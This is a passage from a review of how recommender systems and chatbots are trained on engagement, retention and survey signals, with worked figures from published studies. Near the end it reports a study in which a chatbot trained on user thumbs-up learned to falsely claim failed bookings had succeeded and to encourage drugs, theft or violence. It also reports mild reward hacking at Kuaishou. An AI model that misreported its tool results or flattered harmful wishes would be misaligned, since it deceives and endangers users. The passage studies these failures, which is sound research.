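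To reduce noise, the researchers divided each actual gap by a predicted one. They calculated the predicted gap by multiplying the gap length that 60% of returns fall within by the predicted chance that the user would take longer. If that length is 20 hours, a heavy user with a 10% chance of taking longer has a predicted gap of 2 hours, and an occasional user with an 80% chance has one of 16 hours. If the heavy user returns after 4 hours and the occasional user after 12, their ratios are 2 and 0.75. The occasional user's return counts as the better result, even though the gap was longer. The researchers capped the ratio at 3 to limit the influence of very long absences.

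Very active users would still have dominated the data, so the team trained separate agents for more and less active users. By the time a user returns, the agent may also have changed a great deal since it chose the weights, so the team designed the training to rely less on old choices that the current agent would be unlikely to make.

In a simulator, an agent trained on return time alone brought users back after 1.961 days on average, compared with 2.036 for a standard automated search. Adding the helper rewards and the other fixes reduced this to 1.892 days. These additions accounted for nearly half of the total improvement over the automated search, though the researchers did not test them one by one.

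In the live test, Kuaishou compared the agent with the same kind of automated search. After about 100 days, app opens were up 0.45%, daily active users 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seventh-day retention 0.063%. These are good results for such a large app, where the researchers consider 0.1% more daily users or 0.01% more retention statistically significant. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply, which the paper does not explain. If the effect on daily users had followed the one-month half-life, it would have been only about 0.06% after two weeks, too small to be significant.

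It is less clear how much of this gain came from retention. The agent adjusts the weights at every request, while an automated search usually finds one set for everyone, so personalization may explain some of the gain. The researchers also gave the return-time and helper estimates a weight of 1 each, but measured the first as a capped ratio and the second largely in seconds. Unless they rescaled them, engagement would have had far more influence than the equal weights suggest.

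The method uses retention to adjust the weights on the fast signals. It still scores every video from predicted engagement, and none of the weights can be negative. If being provocative raises all eight of a video's predictions, the agent can shift weight toward the least affected ones but can't cancel the bias.

Return time can also fall without users getting more from the app. Someone who opens it ten times a day for three minutes each time has much shorter gaps between visits than someone who watches for half an hour each evening, but doesn't obviously get more from it. App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users, so at least some of the increase in opens probably came from people opening the app more often on the same day.

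### Maximizing watch time near a reference

Kuaishou researchers also developed a method that treats watch time as the main goal and other interactions as constraints. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that they first tried adding all the signals into one reward. But watch time dominated that reward, because every video produces watch time while dozens may pass without a like or share.

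The problem was worst for negative feedback. In a public dataset of short-video viewing, only 0.048% of views led to a "hate" reaction. By an offline estimate, a recommender trained on the summed reward would get 28% more of these reactions than one that imitated the existing system. Estimating each signal with its own critic and then adding the estimates reduced hate reactions by 8%, and the researchers' full method reduced them by 19%.

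The method has two stages. The researchers first train one recommender for each secondary signal, then train the main recommender to maximize watch time while staying close to these references. With a single reference, the best solution is

probability of a video ∝ reference probability × exp(watch-time advantage / λ),

where the advantage is how much more watch time the video should bring than the recommender's usual choice, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. This is the same form as the solution for language model training in the first section. But the reference here is a recommender trained on a different signal, so staying close to it brings in information that watch time lacks.

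Suppose the reference recommends one video 30% of the time and a second 10% of the time, and the second video's watch-time advantage is larger by 1. At λ = 1, the second video's relative score is 10 × 2.7 = 27, so the first stays ahead with 30. At λ = 0.5, the second video's score rises to 10 × 7.4 = 74, which puts it ahead of the first.

The live test compared three versions with Kuaishou's existing ranking model:

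| Version | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the summed reward on every measure, so it kept most of the gain in shares without losing watch time relative to the summed reward. But the team held the models fixed and tested them within a single day, so the results don't measure retention. The constraint also limits how far the recommender moves, and does not guarantee a minimum number of shares. Since all the signals measure engagement, the method keeps frequent signals from overwhelming rare ones but does not correct errors common to both.

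### OneRec's learned preference score

In 2025 Kuaishou introduced OneRec, which recommends a video by generating a short code that identifies it, much as a language model generates words. It replaces the usual chain of separate models that pick and rank candidates. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *OneRec* that an early version, trained partly on a reward model's scores, increased watch time by 1.6%.

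The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents a learned preference score, the P-Score, as an alternative to hand-set weights. One network predicts each user action, and its last layer produces a single score p. Training compares p with whether the user took each action, and multiplies each action's error by a weight.

This moves the weights but does not remove them. With the error measure that Kuaishou used, the p with the lowest expected error is

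p = (w_1 × P_1 + w_2 × P_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …),

where P_1, P_2 and so on are the true probabilities of the actions. For example, if a long view has a weight of 1 and a probability of 50%, and a like has a weight of 4 and a probability of 5%, the ideal score is (0.5 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.14. A perfectly trained P-Score would therefore rank videos exactly as a weighted sum of accurate predictions would. Engineers still adjust the weights, and any advantage over the old formula has to come from better predictions or from how the network departs from this ideal.

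The engineers also tested a single reward, the predicted probability that a user would really watch a video. This raised watch time by about 5 to 6% over the traditional system in most versions, but users viewed around 14% fewer videos. Even before reinforcement learning, views fell further as the system generated more candidates, from a 4% drop with 32 candidates to a 16% drop with 512, while the predicted probability kept rising. Presumably a larger pool let the system select more strictly on that one prediction.

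Kuaishou's engineers acknowledged "slight reward hacking" in one comparison and blamed the definition of the reward. Letting the model learn from its own current recommendations instead of those of its frozen starting version raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou considers significant. This is milder than the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found in language models, since the real outcome did not get worse.

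Adding the P-Score to OneRec as the reward increased time in the app by 0.26%, watch time by 0.21% and videos viewed by 0.17%. Combining signals therefore avoided the trade-off between watching longer and watching more videos.

Without extra filters, OneRec showed far more videos from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos, than the old system did. To correct this, Kuaishou multiplied the P-Score of these videos by a number below 1 whenever their share of recommendations exceeded a set limit. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. The correction relied on a label from outside the engagement data, as did YouTube's demotion of borderline videos.

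### Real reactions instead of predicted ones

Kuaishou's next version learned from users' actual behavior. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that this reduces the risk of reward hacking, because there is no reward model to exploit. The system compares how long a user watches a video with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length. If someone usually watches half of a 30-second video, watching 28 seconds is a strong signal, while watching a minute of a ten-minute video may not be. The top quarter of views by this measure get a reward of +1, videos the user explicitly dislikes get −1, and the rest get 0. The comparison removes much of the advantage that long videos kept under YouTube's valued watchtime.

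Kuaishou then compared the reward model, real feedback and a mixture of the two. All three used the new version's design, and the table gives changes from the first version in the main app:

| Measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
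| Videos saved | +1.9% | +1.4% | +9.7% |

The report describes the loss from combining the two rewards as minimal. This is fair for time in the app, but watch time did worse with both rewards than with either alone. In Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, watch time fell by 0.4% with both.

The released version used only real feedback, to keep the system simple. This avoids errors in predicting what people will do, but not errors in interpreting what they did. Someone who compulsively watches a video to the end still produces a reward of +1. The engineers also acknowledge that their rule links short-term viewing to long-term value without directly optimizing it. OneRec's reward therefore does not include retention, although its tests measure it.

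In a separate test where OneRec-V2 handled all requests from 1% of traffic, likes, comments and similar interactions rose by 9.6 to 29.2%. But views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. If this happened for all users, new creators might post less, which a test on 1% of traffic can't measure.

### What return visits leave out

People may return to an app from habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research making this point. They study what they call tolerance, which is when someone keeps watching or browsing after realizing they aren't interested. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents associated tolerance with wasted time and frustration. In live tests on a video platform, training the recommender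 to treat tolerance differently from interest raised next-day retention by up to 0.67%.

This suggests that retention can correct errors in engagement signals when wasted time drives people away. It can't when people keep coming back out of habit, because habit then skews both measures in the same way. Meta has tried asking users whether they intend to return, which gives somewhat different evidence.

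Retention measures can also improve because people leave. Kuaishou's main retention measure is LT7. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (Wang, 2023) defines it as the average number of days that users active on a given day are active in the week starting that day. Suppose an app has 70 people who come every day and 70 who come once a week, ten on each day. On any day 80 people are active, and LT7 is (70 × 7 + 10 × 1) / 80 = 6.25. If all the weekly users quit, the app loses half its users, but LT7 rises to 7.

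Wang therefore recommends trusting a rise in LT7 only if daily active users hold steady or increase. The test of the weight-setting agent meets this condition because daily users rose too. OneRec's results include LT7 gains of 0.03 to 0.08% but no figures for daily users. The agent's reward may have a similar weakness, because it arrives when a user comes back and the agent's paper describes no rule for people who never do.

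A changing user base can also make an experiment's result misleading, even when the experiment measures the right thing. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models an app that new users keep joining and dissatisfied users leave. In one simulation, three quarters of the users get recommendations with a quality of 0.75, and the rest get 0.25. A new algorithm changes these to 0.70 and 0.44. Average quality rises at once from 0.625 to 0.637 and fewer people leave, so the change looks better in an A/B test. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period. But the better-served group gradually shrinks, and average quality settles at 0.611, with 3.5% fewer users than before the change.

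Ma questions whether even Kuaishou's 150-day test was long enough to rule out such a reversal. The model shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common, and it would require a change that helps one group while hurting another. Kuaishou's gains had roughly leveled off by the end of the test, which is mildly reassuring.

### Retention at Pinterest and on a job site

Pinterest found a simpler way to connect return visits to particular items. Its users save posts, called Pins, to their profiles and often look at them again. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the recommender to predict whether a user would save a Pin and revisit it within a week, and added this prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term. In a two-month test with 24 million users, active users rose by 0.1%.

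People who revisited a saved Pin sooner were also active on more days over the next month. The researchers point out that this may be because active users revisit sooner, so the pattern alone would have been a poor reason to use the signal, and the randomized test is much better evidence.

On the Japanese job site Wantedly Visit, recruiters see recommended candidates and can message them. Candidates who got few messages were more likely to leave, so Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) raised the ranking scores of suitable candidates with fewer than three recent messages in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*. In a four-week test, candidates ranked the new way had about 4% lower odds of leaving, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). There was no sign that more companies left. The test had roughly 20,000 candidates in each group, too few to determine whether a modest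 benefit was real.

### Choosing faster stand-ins for retention

Most companies can't wait 100 days to judge every change, so they look for proxy metrics, which respond quickly and predict the long-term outcome. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) studied such metrics at Google. A good proxy is sensitive, meaning it often detects an effect in a short test, and directional, meaning it moves the same way as the long-term outcome. Among 70 metrics from a large recommender, the more sensitive ones tended to be less directional. The short-term number of daily active users was the best predictor of the long-term number but also the least sensitive metric.

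Combining metrics can make an effect easier to detect. Suppose a ranking change raises daily users by 0.02%, with a standard error of 0.02%, so the increase can't be distinguished from noise. The change also raises the share of people who watch something satisfying from the homepage by 0.30%, with a standard error of 0.10%. An equal mix of the two metrics rises by 0.16%, with a standard error of about 0.05% if the errors are independent. That increase is easy to detect, and the mix still includes daily users, the outcome the company cares about.

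The team searched for weights at which neither sensitivity nor directionality could be improved without reducing the other. They fitted the weights on about 300 past experiments and tested the resulting proxy on more than 500 later ones. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term count of daily users. When the long-term effect on daily users was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in these tests, and did so in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) also uses past tests to find the best weighted combination of metrics.

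Participants at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues were less enthusiastic about elaborate proxies. They found that the short-run version of the target metric was often hard to beat, and that managers distrust a score when nobody can explain why it changed. They mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decisions as the target metric, while Google's team cared more about detecting small effects, which may explain much of the disagreement.

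Google's "long-term" outcome was the average number of daily users in the last week of a 30-day experiment. If a ranking change takes a month to reach half its eventual effect, less than half would have appeared by then. Zito and colleagues recommend checking a proxy against a long-running holdout that excludes every change launched because of that proxy. Their company refits the weights every five or six months.

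## Meta's video feeds: adding survey predictions to an engagement ranking

Kuaishou's weight-setting agent received data on whether a user came back only after hours or days. A one-question survey can collect feedback on a specific video within seconds, though few people respond. Meta has used such surveys in two recent video-ranking projects. In both, a small model predicts the survey answers, and its predictions adjust a ranking that still depends mainly on engagement.

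### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

Reels are short videos that Facebook recommends in a continuous feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta shows the question in randomly chosen viewing sessions and collects thousands of answers a day.

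Meta had previously used rules that inferred a user's interests from the groups of videos they engaged with. In an abstract on RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* page, the Meta team explains that such rules easily get caught in a feedback loop. If the feed shows someone mostly football, most of what they watch will be football, and the rule will infer that they want more of it.

Some people are more willing to respond to surveys than others, so showing the survey at random doesn't make the answers representative. Meta therefore weights the answers to correct for both sampling and nonresponse. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 occasional users see the survey. Among the heavy users, 100 answer, 80 of them positively. Among the occasional users, 20 answer, 8 of them positively. The raw total is 88 positive answers out of 120, or 73%. Weighting each answer by one divided by its group's response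 rate (10% for heavy users, 2% for occasional users) counts the two groups equally and gives 60%.

This weighting corrects only for differences the platform can observe. If occasional users answer mainly when they loved a video, the weighted figure is still too high, and each of their answers now counts five times as much as a heavy user's.

The main Reels ranker is a large model that predicts many user actions. Meta trained a much smaller model on the survey answers, which it first reduced to two categories. The small model takes the large one's predictions as inputs, along with features of the video and the user's behavior, and estimates the probability that the video matches the user's interests. The final ranking formula uses that probability to give likely matches what Meta calls a "modest boost" and to demote unlikely ones. Meta also uses the small model earlier, to choose which videos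 the ranker considers.

The offline results compare the survey model with the old rule:

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were matches. Out of 1,000 videos with 393 real matches, the old rule would find 178 and wrongly pick 191 others. The survey model would find 260 and wrongly pick 151. This is a big improvement, but the baseline was weak, since a rule that never predicted a match would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

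The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.41 between predictions and survey answers, up from 0.14. That is higher than the typical 0.2 that one platform reported at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention improved too but gives no figure, and it doesn't say how long the tests ran or define total engagement. The engagement measure probably counts actions such as likes and shares, because a 5.2% gain is much larger than the changes in time spent at YouTube or Kuaishou.

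The ratings came from real answers, so they show that the small model's predictions remained accurate once the feed began using them. But Meta trained the model to raise these same ratings. The drop in rule violations is better evidence that the feed improved in other ways, though the drop is small.

### How a model built on engagement predictions can add information

A model trained on survey answers can correct engagement predictions even though they are its main inputs, because the answers mostly add information about how to interpret them. A long predicted watch time might mean interest or just suspense, and the model can learn from a few thousand answers which patterns of predicted behavior go with each.

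The linear model from the first section makes this concrete. Let v be how well a video matches the user's interests and b be bait, such as a promised ending that never comes. Suppose that:

- predicted watch time = v + b
- predicted likes = v + 0.2b
- survey answer = v, plus noise

A model fitted to enough survey answers will learn to compute 1.25 × likes − 0.25 × watch time, which equals v. Engineers setting the weights by hand might never have tried a negative weight on watch time.

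This depends on bait affecting the two inputs differently. If both equal v + b, no combination of them can separate interest (v) from bait (b). When v and b are independent and have equal variance, the best prediction of the survey answer is half of v + b, which contains as much bait as interest even though the real answers contain no bait. If Meta already ranked videos by v + b, adding the predicted answers would not change their order.

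The survey model therefore inherits any error that all its inputs share. Features of the video itself can help, for example if certain titles tend to get low ratings. The model also inherits weak predictions about people who have done little on the app, and Meta lists sparse user histories among its unsolved problems. If engineers retrain the main ranker, the meaning of the inputs changes, so they also need to refit the survey model.

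### Asking people whether they will return

The second project chose a question closer to what the company wants to know. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, which appeared at the ICWSM conference in 2026, asked users of a large Meta platform how likely they were to come back to it "to view more posts like this." They compared this question with two other surveys, which they ran separately under the same conditions in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025:

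| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user is to return for more posts like this | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | How far the video matches the user's interests | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 |

The surveys could appear after any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. This is an advantage over Kuaishou's satisfaction survey, which appears only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Kuaishou's rule ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out the videos they rejected fastest.

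Answers to the return question correlated with Worth Your Time at 0.63 and with Interest Matching at 0.58. In the October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70, which is impossible because neither interval contains its estimate. The published version gives the same correlations with intervals of 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60.

The researchers also measured the overlap between the survey answers and each engagement signal using mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other. It was below 0.15 for every signal, and they concluded that the survey provides distinct information.

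That is probably right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. An action that users take on 2% of videos can carry at most about 0.14 bits of information, so unless the researchers rescaled the measure, it would score below 0.15 even if it were perfectly related to the survey answers. For two normally distributed variables, 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the unit. The researchers also compared the signals one at a time, and several weak signals together can predict an answer much better than each one alone.

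But the less a survey overlaps with engagement, the harder its answers are to predict from engagement. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat the fact that satisfied Kuaishou users also watch and interact more as evidence that the survey answers are valid. Survey answers must be predictable enough from available data to help rank videos that nobody has rated, but they add nothing if engagement predicts them perfectly.

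### Predicting who comes back the next day

Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether each survey helped to predict if a user would return the next day. Their baseline model already knew the user's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, what the user did with the video, and details such as topic and age group. They added one survey answer at a time:

| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
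|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The return question removed almost a quarter of the errors, and the other two questions made almost no difference. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

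This is a surprisingly large gain from one answer about one video, and part of it may reflect the user's general habits rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" about almost anything, while someone about to delete it may answer "very unlikely." The part of the answer that reflects these habits helps predict who returns, but it doesn't help rank videos, because a ranking only compares videos for the same user.

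The Reels project is another reason for caution, because Meta says that adding the Interest Matching question to the ranking improved retention, even though answers to that question did almost nothing to predict next-day return. These results can both be true because the prediction test compares people who happened to give different answers, while the A/B test changes which videos people see. The prediction test is therefore a fairly poor guide to which survey will work best in a ranking formula.

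The gain for users with little history also relied on their real survey answers. The live feed has to use predicted answers for nearly all users, and these are likely to be least accurate for those with little history.

### Boosts, demotions and an untouched middle

To use the survey in the feed, the researchers trained a simple model to tell "likely" and "very likely" answers from "unlikely" and "very unlikely" ones. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating the two groups. The model's inputs include predicted engagement, details of the video, past interactions and signs of negative feedback.

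If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the final score is the old score plus an adjustment:

- if p is above 0.76, add α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, change nothing

Engineers can tune α and β, with β between 0 and 1. With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.90 gains 0.05 and one with p = 0.50 is unchanged. A video with p = 0.18 loses 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

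The researchers chose the thresholds by how often the model's predictions were correct. When p was above 0.76, 80% of its positive predictions were correct. For the demotion they accepted 60%, so about two in five demoted videos may not deserve it. A demotion that starts at zero and grows as p falls therefore makes sense, but the boost jumps to its full size at 0.76, much like the satisfaction threshold in YouTube's reward.

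A 14-day A/B test gave these changes, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |

The paper calls these changes percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are probably relative changes.

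The effect on sessions barely differs from zero, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.056. A small effect is not surprising after two weeks, because a ranking change has typically produced only about a quarter of its eventual effect on daily users by then. As at Kuaishou, more sessions don't necessarily mean more days of use. The paper's table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show how many other measures showed no significant change.

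The drop in reports and negative feedback is much clearer, but it is less certain that the survey caused it. The small model also used signs of negative feedback as inputs, and a demotion rule built on those signs alone might have reduced reports too. A third group of users, with the same boosts and demotions computed without survey answers, would have shown how much the survey contributed.

Bakhshi and colleagues are more cautious about long-term effects in the published version than in the preprint. In the preprint, they wrote of capturing "long-term user intent." In the published version, they say that next-day predictions and a 14-day test can't establish effects on longer-term value, although the title still includes the phrase "Long-Term User Value."

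### What surveys get wrong

Item-level surveys have several weaknesses that better modeling can only partly fix. The most basic is that answers are rare. Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those get a response, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. Meta's three questions were all about whether a video was good for the user, but only one helped predict return visits. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with quality measures they already trusted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This is a sensible way to find a useful signal, but a survey chosen this way is no longer independent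 evidence that users share the company's idea of quality.

"Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, which is one reason answers bunch at the top of the scale. The return model groups the top two answers, so it doesn't rely on a distinction that respondents may not make consistently. But like YouTube's four-star cutoff, this grouping can't separate good videos from excellent ones.

Some people answer surveys without thinking, and *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper about TikTok's surveys, lists random answers as an unsolved problem. Random answers matter most when the question is about something rare. If 1% of videos really bother viewers, and 5% of respondents pick yes or no at random, then random "yes" answers make up 2.5% of all answers and sincere ones only 0.95%, so more than 70% of the complaints are noise.

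Weak predictions can still be useful. If predicted and real answers have a correlation of 0.2, choosing the video with the highest prediction out of 100 gives a real answer about half a standard deviation above average. This assumes the correlation is the same for extreme predictions as for ordinary ones, which is less likely when selection is strict.

Even accurate survey answers may favor content the designer didn't want. In the Twitter study, for example, users asked for hostile posts from their own side. The return question could similarly favor habitual viewing, since someone who can't stop watching a certain type of video might truthfully say they are very likely to come back for more.

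*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes a way to depend less on any single survey question by treating many signals together as noisy measures of a hidden preference. Milli and colleagues tried a similar approach at Twitter. Both need an assumption about how the signals relate to what people value.

### A capped adjustment or a full term

TikTok uses survey predictions more directly than Meta's return project does. Yu and colleagues predict the probability of each unfavorable answer, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that a video is sexual. The ranking formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the scores for likes, follows and other actions. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

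These drops are similar in size to those in Meta's 14-day test. This suggests that a capped adjustment can achieve about as much, but the evidence is weak because the platforms, questions and existing rankings all differed. Neither company has published a test of the two methods on the same feed.

A cap's main advantage is limiting the damage from prediction errors. Suppose the survey model gives a video a 99% chance of a positive answer when the true chance is 60%. In a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on the survey, this error adds 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195 to the score. Under the capped rule with α = 0.05, it adds only 0.05. The cap also removes any reward for pushing the prediction further above 0.76, so video makers gain less from learning what raises the survey model's predictions. An uncapped term keeps rewarding higher predictions, so the videos at the top of the feed will increasingly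 be ones the model overrates.

But a cap also limits how much the survey can correct. In the linear model, cancelling a bias requires an opposing term that grows with it. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the survey can change the gap between two videos by at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.24. A video that gains a lead of 0.30 in engagement from bait will stay ahead even if the model predicts with certainty that the user would reject it. A full term with a large enough weight could reverse that order.

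YouTube's valued watchtime goes further, giving no credit for minutes watched when the predicted rating is below four stars. That makes sense only if the predictions are accurate. When they are as weak as the correlation of 0.2 suggests, a small adjustment that leaves uncertain cases unchanged seems better, and engineers can allow larger adjustments as the survey model improves.

Kuaishou instead uses its survey to train the main ranker. A separate part of the network learns from the answers, so that the much larger behavioral dataset doesn't outweigh them. Kuaishou then trains the ranker to place videos that satisfied users above ones that didn't, using a method adapted from language model training called direct preference optimization. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Training the ranker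 on the survey avoids a separate boost in the ranking formula, but makes the survey's influence on any one video harder to see or limit.

A cap also works only if the engagement score has a sensible range. Subtracting a fixed amount would have made no difference to the Facebook posts that scored a billion in 2019.

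## Chatbots trained on single conversational signals

Recommender companies spent years learning the faults of clicks and watch time before they corrected for them with surveys. Chatbot developers have less experience with their signals, which mostly come from what users do in conversation, such as replying, complaining or asking for another answer. Several studies trained or steered a chatbot with one such signal at a time, which makes each signal's faults easier to see.

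### What BlenderBot's users rewarded

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison. It used 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, between August 2022 and January 2023, and as many from the bot.

Each bot message was labeled good or bad based on what the user did next. Under the "replied" label, a message was good if the user replied at all. Under the "length" label, the reply had to contain at least 5 words in one version and at least 20 in another. Other labels required a reply of at least 5 words with a certain tone, such as joy, as detected by existing classifiers.

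The researchers trained a separate model on each label to predict whether a message would be good. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the model picked the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies. GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behavior, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Label | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic and seeking information |
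|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| User replied | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5 points | 19% | 9.5% | 8% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6% | 3.5% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% | 8% |

Training on the "replied" label produced the most controversial messages, and crowdworkers didn't prefer them. People answer a chatbot that provokes them, much as they answer provocative posts on Facebook and X. Crowdworkers most preferred the replies from training on the 20-word label, even though these were more often unfriendly, so a preference test alone would not have revealed the unfriendliness.

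Some of these differences may be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is only seven replies. The fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is much harder to explain by chance.

The last two labels combine length with a pleasant tone. Adding joy to the five-word label cut controversial replies from 19% to 8.5%, correcting a problem with using length alone. It didn't reduce off-topic questions, perhaps because a friendly but irrelevant question can get a long and cheerful answer. Positive sentiment did seem to reduce them, though the numbers are small. Pang and colleagues warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice.

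BlenderBot had only about 3 billion parameters, and picking the best of 20 candidate replies is a mild method by later standards. It can make any reply at most 20 times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no fixed limit.

### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested similar signals on Chai, an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies and a reward model chose one. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would keep the reply without pressing the button that regenerates it, and the third predicted whether both would happen. Each version got its own group of new users for 30 days. The table gives changes relative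 to the same chatbot without a reward model:

| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Chai normally ran the 30-day test only on reward models that beat the previous best on conversation length, a requirement the regeneration model would not have met.

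Combining the labels gave the best retention, but the lead over the regeneration label alone is 5.6 points, and each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. The lead over the continuation label is much clearer. It is unclear why the regeneration label worked so well, since the continuation label reduced regenerations just as much.

Chai also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Ratings seem to have been more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones, as with video surveys where most answers are near the top of the scale.

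Irvine and colleagues did not measure harms. They treat long conversations and return visits as signs of enjoyment, but on a companion app both can also come from loneliness or dependence, in which case both signals would be misleading for the same reason.

A later field test also found that different signals favored different behavior. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall, with software that adjusted how fast and in how much detail it spoke. When the reward was a conversation of at least two turns, fast and detailed speech had the highest success rate, 70 of 117 conversations. When the reward was a goodbye or thank-you at the end, the same style failed in all eight attempts. Eight attempts is a small sample, but a style that succeeded 38% of the time, like the better ones in that test, would fail eight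 times in a row only about 2% of the time.

### Thumbs-up from users a model can influence

A thumbs-up is a more deliberate judgment than a reply, but a chatbot can influence the person giving it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, toward conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

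In one setting, simulated users asked for a flight or other booking and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to provide it.

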